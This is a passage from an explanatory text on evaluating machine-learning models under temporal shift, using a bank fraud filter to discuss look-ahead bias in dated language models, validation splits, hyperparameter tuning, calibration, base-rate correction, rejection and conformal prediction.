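A temporal split orders only the bank's own data, but a pretrained model has also learned from data collected elsewhere. If the bank tests a recent language model by having it rate merchants as they appeared in 2019, its training data may include reports from 2021 about which of them turned out to be scams. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, and one way to avoid it is to train models only on text from before a set date.

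For *DatedGPT* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter language models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They asked the models whether each of 61,290 news headlines was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and compared the answers with the next day's return. In the clean test, they gave each headline to the model with the previous year's cutoff, and in the biased test they gave every headline to the 2024 model.

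For each one-standard-deviation rise in the models' ratings, returns were 0.283 percentage points higher in the clean test and 0.330 points higher in the biased one. Look-ahead could therefore have inflated the result by about a sixth. Some of that difference may be due to the 2024 model being slightly better in general, since its average benchmark score was 41.8, compared with 39.4 for the 2013 model.

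Yan and colleagues also tested whether the 2024 model's ratings added anything to those of the clean models, and found a highly significant premium of 0.264 points. This is weaker evidence of look-ahead than it seems, because two imperfect ratings of the same headline usually predict better together than either does alone, even if neither model was trained on later data. A second set of clean models, trained from different random starting points, would show how much of the premium comes from combining ratings. An older family of dated models, ChronoGPT, showed no significant premium, but its clean predictions were weak.

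Developers who cannot train dated models often compare a model's forecasts of events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that it has memorised the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested this check on five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have memorised the answers, yet four of the five did better on the older questions and so failed the check. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, because a model's training data is legitimately more informative about the period close to its cutoff.

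They also prove that scores alone cannot separate the effect of recency from that of leakage. If a model's average squared error on events before its cutoff is 0.15, its error without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and asking more questions does not narrow the range. Even a faint memory can distort the score. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

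Measuring leakage requires outside information, such as a second model whose cutoff comes before all the test events. If the first model's error rises by 0.05 between events before its cutoff and events after it, and the second model's error on the same events rises by 0.02, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.03. This assumes that recency affects both models equally. Another method is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since the effect of recency should fade gradually. When Zhang and Stadie applied such methods to current models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged. Their methods could have missed small leaks.

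Dated models avoid the problem but are weaker. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained dated models with up to 4 billion parameters. The largest averaged 58.1% on seven reasoning benchmarks, against 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. That is a considerable gap, although they argue that eliminating look-ahead reduces performance very little. Their argument is more convincing for financial news. In Yan and colleagues' headline test, Kelly and colleagues' dated model did slightly better than Gemma-3-4B, though worse than the larger Llama-2-7B. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, describe the accuracy of their dated models as a conservative lower bound, which seems the right way to treat such results.

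Training on text from the distant past can also give a model outdated word meanings. *NoLBERT* (2025) calls this lookback bias and gives the example of "running a program", which meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. Its model was trained only on text written between 1976 and 1995.

The rest of the system needs a cutoff too. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) notes that a language model with a training cutoff protects a test only if the encoder that finds or represents its input also has one. Even a date-limited web search can leak later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes one that returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. The choice of questions can also leak information. If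 a company closes, later news mentions it less, so test questions written from that news will tend to leave it out. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not solve the problem, because language models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

### Opponents who have not met the new filter

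Even a temporal test with no leakage doesn't show how opponents will respond to a new model. The frauds in the bank's test data come from people who were trying to get past the filter in use at the time. If $f_{\text{old}}$ is that filter, and $Q(f)$ is the distribution of payments that fraudsters and customers produce when the bank uses filter $f$, the test estimates the new filter's risk under the old distribution, $R_{Q(f_{\text{old}})}(f)$, but its risk in use will be $R_{Q(f)}(f)$.

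In the earlier example, the filter that used the phone's language setting caught 80% of frauds until thieves began to fake the setting, while the filter that used the account's age stayed at 65%. Any test set from before the launch would favour the language filter, and a larger one would only estimate the 80% more precisely. Rolling evaluation on old records has the same limitation, because a simulated filter blocks no real thieves and so gives them no reason to adapt. Similarly, malware writers from 2015 to 2018 were probably trying to get past the app stores' checks rather than Drebin. Drebin's 47% therefore reflects four years of change, but probably not what would happen if attackers tried to defeat it.

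The bank can get closer to an answer by attacking the new filter itself. For each of $n$ recorded frauds $x_i$, it lists the altered versions $\mathcal{A}(x_i)$ that a thief could afford to make, including the original, and counts the fraud as caught only if the filter flags them all:

$$\text{recall under attack} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x_i)} f(x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is 1 if the filter flags $x'$ and 0 otherwise. If the filter flags 80 of 100 recorded frauds but misses 30 of those when the language setting changes, its recall under attack is 50%.

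This figure covers only the tricks the bank thought of. Once developers have adjusted the filter to resist them, the list is another fixed test set, and thieves can look for a trick that isn't on it. A trial on a small share of live payments tests the filter against real fraudsters, but it may still give too high a figure, since they have little reason to change their methods while the old filter handles nearly all their payments.

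## Tuning: choosing settings for a period not yet seen

Training finds a model's parameters, but developers must set other values, called hyperparameters, before it starts. These include the depth of a decision tree, the size of each correction and the penalty on large parameters. Choices from earlier steps, such as the vocabulary size or the length of the training window, are also fixed before training, and *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) extends the term to data preparation. Developers usually train a model with each combination of settings, score every model on held-out data called the validation set, and choose the settings that score best.

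Early stopping applies the same method to the length of training. Each tree that XGBoost adds improves the fit to the training data, but after a while errors on the validation set start to rise. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) let XGBoost add up to 10,000 trees and stopped it once 300 in a row had failed to improve results on the validation set.

Guo's sixth step is to choose the settings that score best in his fifth. The best of 50 trials scores best partly by luck on those particular cases, so its score is too high to be a reliable estimate of future performance. An unbiased estimate requires a third set of data, the test set, which is not used to make any choice.

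### Three uses for the newest labels

When the order of cases doesn't matter, developers lose little by splitting the data at random into three parts. But the bank wants to use its newest labelled payments to train the filter on recent fraud, to choose settings that suit that fraud, and to estimate how well the filter will do next month.

Suppose the bank tests on its newest 30 labelled days and validates on the 30 days before those. Labels take 60 days to arrive, so the training data would end 120 days before the filter goes live instead of 60. Filter A from the earlier comparison, which loses 2 points of recall a month, would start at 72% instead of 76%.

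The bank can recover most of this loss by refitting. Once it has chosen the settings and tested the result, it trains again with the same settings on all its labelled payments. That leaves no held-out data to test the final filter. It also leaves no validation set for early stopping, so the bank has to reuse the number of trees from the earlier run. Many benchmarks skip refitting, so their models are never trained on data from the validation period.

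The newest labelled cases can also be unrepresentative. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) used only finished trials. When the researchers sorted these by start date, the latest part contained too many short, small trials, because longer ones that started at the same time were still running. Sorting by completion date reduced the difference. The bank would have a similar problem if it validated on last month's payments, because the only known frauds would be those that staff or quick customers had noticed.

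### Random validation with a future test

In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that validating on the latest period before the test can be a poor choice, although developers who expect change usually do this. They took the eight industrial tables of TabReD, kept each test set in the future, and changed only how they divided the earlier data into training and validation sets. Choosing the validation cases at random improved the average result of all 11 methods they compared, by 2.17% overall.

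They report the largest gains for retrieval-based models, but their average leaves out each model's best and worst tables. When all tables are included, a simple MLP (4.3%) and a transformer for tables (3.8%) gained more on average than the retrieval models ModernNCA (2.5%) and TabR (2.0%). ModernNCA's average rank among the 11 models improved from 6.5 to 4.75, while TabR's worsened from 7.4 to 8.0.

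The gains also came from very few tables. The figures below are calculated from Cai and Ye's scores for the two retrieval models, a network ensemble called TabM, and three tree ensembles. A gain means a higher AUC or a lower error.

| Model | Average gain, all eight | Offer redeemed | House prices | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 2.5% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 0.3% |
| TabR | 2.0% | 8.4% | 10.9% | −0.5% |
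| TabM | 1.5% | 6.4% | 6.5% | −0.1% |
| XGBoost | 1.8% | 7.6% | 7.2% | −0.1% |
| CatBoost | 2.1% | 9.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| LightGBM | 1.7% | 8.9% | 5.3% | −0.1% |

On the other six tables, random validation made almost no difference on average. On loan defaults, the table most like the bank's, it made all six models slightly worse. Cai and Ye found that the other two tables, offers and house prices, had the cases spread most unevenly over time. The result shows that temporal validation can produce worse models, but not that random validation is generally better.

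### Older training data or misleading validation

A random split lets the model train on cases right up to the test period, and it also draws the validation cases from the same dates as the training cases. Cai and Ye separated the effects of these two changes with four further splits, using MLP-PLR, ModernNCA and TabM.

| Change | Held fixed | MLP-PLR | ModernNCA | TabM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
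| Train on data closer to the test period | Validation and test sets | +1.6% | +2.2% | +1.1% | +1.62% |
| Validate further from the training period | Training and test sets | +0.5% | +0.4% | +0.8% | +0.59% |
| Validate on data before the training period, not after it | Size of both time gaps | −1.0% | −1.1% | −0.6% | −0.91% |

Cai and Ye call the effect in the top row training lag. The house-price table accounts for about three-quarters of it, and the average gain on the other seven tables was about 0.5%. On the weather table, newer training data made all three models slightly worse. Refitting should recover much of the loss from training lag, since the model would then learn from the newest cases, however they were used before.

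The middle row measures what they call validation bias. If the validation cases come from the week after the training data and the test cases from three months after, the validation score favours settings that work for a week. Using later validation cases favours settings that last. For the bank, this means leaving a 60-day gap between the training and validation periods, because its filter's training data will always be at least that old.

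Cai and Ye's own split puts the validation set at the beginning of the data. The model trains on everything after that, up to the test period, and the developer chooses the settings that best predict the oldest data. This relies on the data changing about as much going back in time as going forward. To check, Cai and Ye measured how far apart inputs from different dates were, and found regular daily, weekly or yearly patterns along with slower trends. The bottom row of the table shows that validating backwards made results worse, but by less than training on older data did.

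Cai and Ye's split gained 2.18% over the usual temporal one, about the same as the random split, and its results were more stable than the random split's. The standard deviation rose by 17% on average, compared with 154% for the random split. Part of that difference arises because they drew three different random splits, so the random figure includes variation between splits, whereas their own split was always the same. XGBoost and LightGBM, whose results otherwise hardly vary, also dominate the average. For the plain MLP and two other networks, random splitting barely changed the standard deviation.

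Validating backwards is least convincing when there is an opponent. A filter trained on this year's payments may detect last year's frauds because fraudsters still use some of the old tricks, but that is little evidence that it will detect tricks they have yet to invent.

### Giving the model the date

Cai and Ye also noticed that the networks' internal features had lost most of the seasonal patterns in the data. They therefore added the date $t$ as an input, written as waves with yearly, monthly, weekly and daily periods $T$,

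$$\left[\sin\frac{2\pi k t}{T},\ \cos\frac{2\pi k t}{T}\right], \qquad k = 1, 2, \ldots,$$

with an optional straight-line trend. The waves put 31 December next to 1 January, whereas a plain day number puts them a year apart.

This time embedding improved eight networks by 0.74% on average. Splitting the date into six ordinary columns, from year to second, made the three networks tested 0.39% worse. But nearly all of the embedding's gain again comes from the house-price table, and the gain on the other seven tables averages less than 0.1%. In their later paper, Cai and Ye say that the embedding has too few dimensions to capture fine detail. They next tried the date-dependent rescaling of features described earlier, which raised the plain MLP's gain from 1.31% to 2.09%.

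### Why the test set must still come later

The case for temporal test sets still holds despite these results. Every comparison used one, and without it Cai and Ye could not have found out which validation split led to better settings. A validation set only has to rank the settings correctly, so a score that is 5 points too high for all of them does no harm, but a test set has to measure accurately how well the model performs.

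Random test sets often give a poor estimate of how a model will perform in a later period. *Aeolus* (2025), a study of flight delays, found that a random test set raised the AUC of seven models by 0.057 on average. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of predicting ad clicks, random test sets gave three models an AUC about 0.014 too high at one date and within 0.001 of the temporal result at another. Because the error varies so much, developers can't correct the score from a random test set by subtracting a standard amount.

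### Larger tables need later validation

TabReD's tables, as Cai and Ye used them, have between 28,000 and 424,000 rows. Rubachev and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight tables with up to about ten million rows. They kept each model's training data the same and changed only the validation set, so training lag could not affect the result. One validation set held random rows from the training period, and the other held data that resembled the test set, taken from a later period for most tables.

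On small training sets, the choice between random and later validation usually made little difference. From about a million rows, random validation could make performance on later data worse. On weather, flight delays and cooking times, an MLP tuned this way kept improving on its own period as training data was added, but got worse on later data. Sanyal and colleagues predicted this reversal for noisy labels and irrelevant features. With later validation, performance on later data generally improved or levelled off. The effect on LightGBM was smaller, and it usually gained a little less from extra data or got slightly worse.

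To find the reason, Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 MLPs with about 10,000 to 10 million parameters. Larger networks did better on test data from the training period, especially when there was more data. On later data, networks with about 100,000 parameters did as well as larger ones on most tables. Tuning on a random validation split therefore selects larger networks than later data require.

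The bank reaches a million payments in ten days, so it should choose settings on a later period and then refit. Rubachev and colleagues suggest refitting for such models but did not test it.

They did test two other uses of recent data, on three tables whose training data they had deliberately made unrepresentative. For flight delays, for example, they trained on March to December 2020 and tested on 2024. An MLP used between 5,000 and 40,000 recent rows for validation, while TabPFN-3.5 took them as extra examples. Adding recent rows steadily improved TabPFN, but adding old ones could still make it worse. The MLP generally coped better with additional old data, and it did about as well with 5,000 validation rows as with 40,000. That suggests keeping the validation set small and training on the rest, although 5,000 of the bank's payments contain only about 50 frauds.

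### Forty frauds and fifty settings

Suppose the bank has 40 labelled frauds for validation and a filter catches 32 of them. The standard error of its 80% recall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{40}} \approx 6.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Now suppose the bank tries 50 settings that all have a true recall of 80% at the same false positive rate. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 13 points too high on average. The bank would expect to catch about 93% of frauds but would catch 80%.

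The errors are not independent, because every setting faces the same 40 frauds. An unusually easy fraud raises all the scores together and gives no setting an advantage. If the errors of any two settings have correlation $\rho$, the winner's score is too high by about

$$2.25 \times 6.3 \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \text{ points}.$$

That is 10 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 4.5 points at 0.9, where two settings disagree on only one or two of the 40 frauds. The shared part of the error doesn't affect the choice of setting, but it still makes the reported recall uncertain by about 6 points, which is another reason to keep a separate test set.

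Tuning can still help when the settings really differ. If their true recalls vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best-looking of 50 settings would truly be about 3.2 points better than average, although it would look 6.4 points better. With independent errors, it would truly be only 1.4 points better.

The bank can learn of more frauds by waiting. After 60 days it knows of roughly 1,000 for each day of payments, and one day's frauds give a standard error of 1.3 points. It knows of far fewer recent frauds that the filter did not select. At 50 random checks a day, staff would need 80 days to find 40. The bank can therefore compare settings more precisely on old frauds than on recent ones.

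Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often noisy selection does harm. They reanalysed tuning runs from seven collections of experiments to check whether the search had selected a better setting and later replaced it with one that only looked better. Among runs in which tuning brought a noticeable improvement at some point, about 60% lost nothing this way, while about 10% ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. Two of the collections had such severe losses in more than 15% of runs, while another had almost none.

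These runs measured the effect of noise. Drift adds another source of error, because the best setting for the validation period may not be the best for the next one. More validation data from the same period would reduce the noise but not this error.

*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* reports that researchers have no agreed remedy. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) offers one that takes little extra work, which is to draw a new random split for every setting. This often improved the final model, and it helped most when each setting was scored on a single validation set. A fixed split may happen to favor a group of similar settings, and changing the split for each setting removes that shared advantage. For time-ordered data, a similar precaution is to score each setting on several past months, always training on earlier data,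 and average the results.

### Models that tie and then diverge

Several models can score equally well even on a very large validation set. Suppose two versions of the filter differ only in their random starting values, and both catch 80% of frauds. The first relies on the account's age and the second on the phone's language setting. We can't choose between them using the validation data, but only the first will keep working once thieves start faking the language setting.

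D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Later work has found large differences of this kind, for example among the tissue-slide models described earlier, which performed equally well on familiar hospitals but differently on a new one. The results of Rubachev and colleagues show that close attention to the training period can be worse than failing to separate the models, because it can select the one that will fail.

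The bank can choose among tied filters by testing them on data not used in tuning, such as later months or frauds altered in features that thieves can easily change. It could also average the tied filters, so that a thief who defeats one doesn't necessarily defeat the rest. Averaging won't help if they all rely on the same cue.

The choice of validation set also affects research on methods meant to withstand shift. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that such a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Papers had used different rules, which made their results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine methods and three selection rules. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best methods across the datasets.

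*SAND-mask* (2021) describes three rules for choosing settings. One takes a random 20% of every training group for validation, and another leaves out a whole group at a time. The "oracle" rule uses data from the test group itself. If the groups are months, this means choosing settings with labels from the future. If a method wins only under that rule, the result is not evidence that it would help a bank.

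Later comparisons such as Wild-Time also found ordinary training hard to beat. But the selection problem has persisted. ADAPT's developers chose their pseudo-labelling settings with labels from after the training period, as did Minnei and colleagues. That comes close to the oracle rule, so their gains are probably larger than a bank would get.

### How often to tune again

Some developers repeat the whole search at every update. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for homelessness services whose developers trained and tested every combination in their grid of settings at each date of analysis, using only outcomes known by then. Because each label covered 12 months, the newest training labels for the January 2019 model recorded outcomes from 2018.

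A full search can take days. On a bank-fraud table with 11 million rows, Rubachev and colleagues needed 67 hours to tune LightGBM with 100 trials and then train it once. TabPack, which trains 64 network configurations together, took 1.7 hours on one graphics processor. A bank could therefore search every week with TabPack, while a weekly LightGBM search would take up more than a third of the week.

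Frequent tuning is worthwhile only if the best settings change by more than the error in choosing them, and often they don't. In the forecasting example, the best window changed slowly with the drift, and nearby windows worked almost as well. If the bank tested 50 settings every month on 40 fraud cases, it would mostly replace one adequate setting with another and report an inflated recall each time.

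The bank could instead retrain every month with the same settings and compare them with a few alternatives every quarter. It should test the alternatives on several past months and switch only if one does better in most of them, by more than sampling error would explain. With 40 frauds and a correlation of 0.9 between the results of two settings, the standard error of their difference is 2.8 points, so a lead of 2 points could easily be chance. A new type of payment, a large increase in data or a new set of features would justify an earlier search, once enough labels have arrived.

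Rules that trigger retraining have settings too. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that a drift detector's settings determine the balance between accuracy and the number of retrainings, and that developers can tune them without retraining the classifiers used in the experiment. *When to Retrain* (2026) uses trigger settings chosen on data with abrupt drift. A trigger tuned that way may respond too slowly to gradual change, so the bank should tune on records that include both kinds of change.

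## Prediction: probabilities, thresholds and refusals

In Guo's seventh step, the model returns "wine" or "beer" for a new drink. Most classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into an answer or an action.

Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank 200 and blocking a genuine payment costs it 10. If a payment's score $p$ is its true chance of being fraudulent, letting it through costs $200p$ on average and blocking it costs $10(1-p)$. The bank should therefore block the payment when

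$$p > \frac{10}{10+200} \approx 4.8\%.$$

If the average fraud shrinks to 100, the right threshold rises to 9.1%, and a bank that keeps the old one will block too many genuine customers. The bank can also apply the formula to each payment separately. It should block a payment of 40 only if the probability of fraud is above 20%, but a payment of 1,000 if it is above 1%.

Developers often choose the threshold that gave the best F1, or a manageable number of alerts, on validation data. This threshold depends on both the base rate at the time and the costs, and the two are hard to separate later. If the bank keeps them separate from the start, it can correct the probability when fraud becomes rarer and move the threshold when costs change.

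Another option is to change the mix of classes in the training data. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives a proven method for doing this for any pair of costs, but argues that the mix has little effect on some standard classifiers. Moving the threshold is more direct and needs no retraining.

### Scores that match frequencies

The cost formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of the payments that a calibrated filter scores at 30%, 30% turn out to be fraudulent. To measure this, researchers sort $N$ predictions into buckets $B_s$ by confidence and compare each bucket's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average gap:

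$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|.$$

A model with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a filter that gives every payment a 1% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated, but it does not separate fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log odds by a constant $T$ fitted on validation data. A score of 88% has log odds of 2, so $T=2$ halves them to 1 and lowers the score to 73%. A $T$ above 1 moves an overconfident model's scores toward 50% without changing how it ranks payments.

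Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well such repairs work after a shift. They distorted two collections of photographs in 80 ways, from slight to severe. In a third test, which involved predicting clicks in advertising data from the company Criteo, they replaced a growing share of the categorical values with random ones. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the shifted datasets, in percentage points. Dropout averages the predictions of one network with random parts switched off, and the ensemble averages those of ten separately trained networks.

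| Data | Single network | With temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 12.7 / 28.8 | 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.4 / 17.4 | 3.7 / 11.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 10.2 / 16.4 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 3.2 / 5.3 |
| Criteo ad clicks | 9.7 / 13.5 | 11.3 / 14.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that calibration gets worse as the shift grows, whatever the method, and that ensembles perform best overall. But on the ad data, which are the most like a bank's, temperature scaling made calibration worse, and the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network. The ensemble had a better Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), but that score also improves when a model separates the classes better.

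Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent image networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, whereas older ones tend to be overconfident. Distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it made the newer networks better calibrated. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, the newer networks' expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of three older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

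This improvement comes from two errors that partly cancel, and recalibration can spoil it by removing only one of them. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one recent network, ConvNeXt, from 9.4 points to 1.6 on ordinary pictures. But it raised the ECE of another, EVA, by 3.4 points on the most severely distorted pictures. The findings also did not hold for medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation.

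In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested their calibration under natural shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and camera locations, instead of artificial distortions. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembling improved calibration with every calibration method tested. For a single model, adding a few unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data helped most. Methods designed specifically for shift did not reliably beat simpler ones. Better calibration after a shift often meant worse calibration before it, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

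Temperature scaling is limited because developers fit $T$ once, on old data. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models for satellite images, one model's ECE on cloudy images was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with a temperature fitted on clear images. The bank could refit $T$ every month, but its newest fully labelled payments would still be 60 days old.

### Correcting for a new base rate

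If only the base rate has changed, the bank can correct its scores without retraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a payment is fraudulent are the odds for payments in general multiplied by a factor that depends on how typical its features are of each class. When the base rate moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, only the first part changes, so

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

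Suppose fraud falls from 1% of payments to 0.2%. The odds of fraud fall from 1:99 to 1:499, so the bank multiplies every payment's odds by $99/499 \approx 0.198$. A score of 50% means odds of 1, which become 0.198, or a probability of about 17%. A score of 90% becomes 64%, and a score of 10% becomes 2.2%. Before the change, a flagged payment had a 44.7% chance of being fraudulent. The formula lowers this to 13.8%, which matches the precision in the earlier table.

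The bank can make the same decisions by keeping the original scores and moving the threshold. An original score of 20% corresponds to a corrected probability of 4.8%, so the bank should now block payments that score above 20%.

The formula also corrects for deliberate changes to the training data. If the bank trains on all 1,000 of a day's frauds but only a random 1,000 of the 99,000 genuine payments, the filter learns a base rate of 50%. In use, a score of 50% means a 1% chance of fraud, and a score of 99% means a 50% chance.

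This correction works only if the scores were calibrated at the old base rate and each class still looks the same. Dive into Deep Learning calls the second condition the strongest assumption in correcting for label shift. It failed on the day fraudsters evaded the filter. The bank, believing that fraud had halved, would roughly halve the odds of every payment. That would have been right for the flagged payments. But the bank would expect 0.1% of the payments that the filter let through to be fraudulent, when the true share was 0.6% because it included the ones the fraudsters had disguised.

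### Refusing to decide

A model can also refuse to decide and refer a case to a person. If a check costs the bank 5 and always gives the right answer, the bank should check a payment when approving it and blocking it would each cost more than 5 on average. With the original costs, the bank should approve payments with a fraud probability below 2.5%, block those above 50%, and have staff check the rest.

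This rule doesn't account for how many checks the staff can make. If the filter refused to decide on just 1% of payments, the staff would get 1,000 cases a day, five times their capacity. The bank would have to narrow the range of scores that leads to refusal until only about 200 payments a day fell inside it. Refusal, like uncertainty sampling, also misses confident mistakes, such as payments from a new fraud scheme that the filter scores at 2%.

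Refusals raise a model's accuracy score without making the model better. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. If it refuses 100 cases on which it would have been right half the time, it gets 850 of the remaining 900 right, and its accuracy rises from 90% to 94.4%. Somebody then has to decide the 100 refused cases. A fair report therefore gives the number of refusals next to the score.

In DRMD, McFadden and colleagues trained an Android malware detector to decide when to refuse a prediction. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. The detector labels each app "harmless" or "malware" or rejects it, and treats each app as an independent decision. A rejection can also serve as a request for the app's true label, so that the app can be added to the retraining data.

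The rewards and penalties for classifying are larger for newer apps, and ten times larger for malware than for harmless apps. For an app that appeared ten months after the first training app, the agent gains 50 points for a right answer if the app is malware and 5 if it is harmless, and loses the same number for a wrong answer. If the agent rejects an app it would have misclassified, it gains a tenth of the penalty it avoided. If it rejects an app it would have classified correctly, it loses ten times the reward it gave up. Rejecting also carries a small penalty.

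As published, these rewards never favour rejection. Suppose the agent leans towards "harmless". If the app is malware, rejecting it gives a reward of 5, while answering "malware" gives 50. If the app is harmless, rejecting it gives −50, while answering "malware" gives −5. The opposite answer has a higher reward than rejection in both cases. The agent's many rejections must therefore come from incomplete learning or from a difference between the published formula and the code.

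McFadden and colleagues tested DRMD on two collections of apps and two sets of features, Drebin's large set and a compact one called Ramda. The table gives the area under time for F1, in per cent, for DRMD without retraining. In the third column, DRMD has no option to reject, and the apps with the least confident predictions are removed at the end of each month instead. The last column gives the score of the best conventional detector with about as many rejections as in the first column.

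| Apps and features | Learned rejection | Rejected a month | Uncertainty rule (rejected a month) | Best conventional detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023, Drebin | 67.4 | 53 | 62.9 (50) | 64.5 |
| 2021–2023, Ramda | 53.8 | 630 | 51.5 (400) | 11.1 |
| 2014–2018, Drebin | 61.1 | 242 | 61.3 (200) | 52.7 |
| 2014–2018, Ramda | 55.4 | 592 | 55.0 (400) | 32.0 |

Across all settings with learned rejection and no retraining, DRMD beat the best conventional detector by 18.7 points on average. Most of that lead comes from the settings with Ramda features, where the conventional detectors did very badly. Learned rejection clearly beat the simple uncertainty rule only in the first row. Each figure comes from a single run.

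Using rejections as label requests worked less well when the agent rejected few apps. On the older apps with Drebin features, it rejected only seven apps a month, and its score fell to 59.2%. McFadden and colleagues topped up the labels to 400 a month by uncertainty sampling, which raised the score to 74.4%, but the best conventional detector scored about 82% with the same number of labels. On the newer apps with the same features, the topped-up version scored 79.0%, more than 11 points above competing detectors.

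The workload would be too high for the bank in any of these cases. DRMD rejected about 1.2% of each month's apps in the first row and about 14% in the second. Those shares of the bank's payments would be about 1,200 and 14,000 a day.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels, built to contain the true one with a chosen probability such as 90%. It works with any model. Developers set aside labelled calibration cases and give each a misfit score, which measures how badly the true label fits the model's prediction. The score can be, for instance, one minus the probability the model gave the true label. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 90%, they take the 900th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

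The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new case's misfit is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it falls within the cut-off 90% of the time. If the data have drifted, the new case's misfit is more likely to rank near the top, and the guarantee fails.

For the fraud filter, a set that contains both labels amounts to a refusal. A 90% guarantee over all payments is of little use, because a filter that always returned only "genuine" would be right for 99% of payments and still miss every fraud. The bank can instead calculate a separate cut-off from past frauds, which guarantees that 90% of frauds have "fraudulent" in their set. This guarantee still holds if frauds become more or less common, provided that they still look the same.

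Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the requirement of exchangeability by adjusting the cut-off as outcomes arrive. The method keeps a working error level $\alpha_t$, and after each outcome it calculates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it. Suppose the target is 0.1, the step is 0.01 and the level starts at 0.1. After a miss it falls to $0.1 + 0.01 \times (0.1 - 1) = 0.091$, which makes the next set larger. After a hit it rises to $0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.101$, which makes the next set slightly smaller. One miss therefore balances nine hits.

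Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ outcomes the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With the values above, the limit is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 0.9 after 10,000. The limit holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses. In tests on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, with a step of 0.005, the method kept close to 90% coverage for all 12 shares, including Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed.

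*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because it covers only the average over the whole stream. A method could meet it by returning every possible label for nine days and none on the tenth. The guarantee also does not extend to any particular customer or type of payment.

### Guarantees that wait for labels

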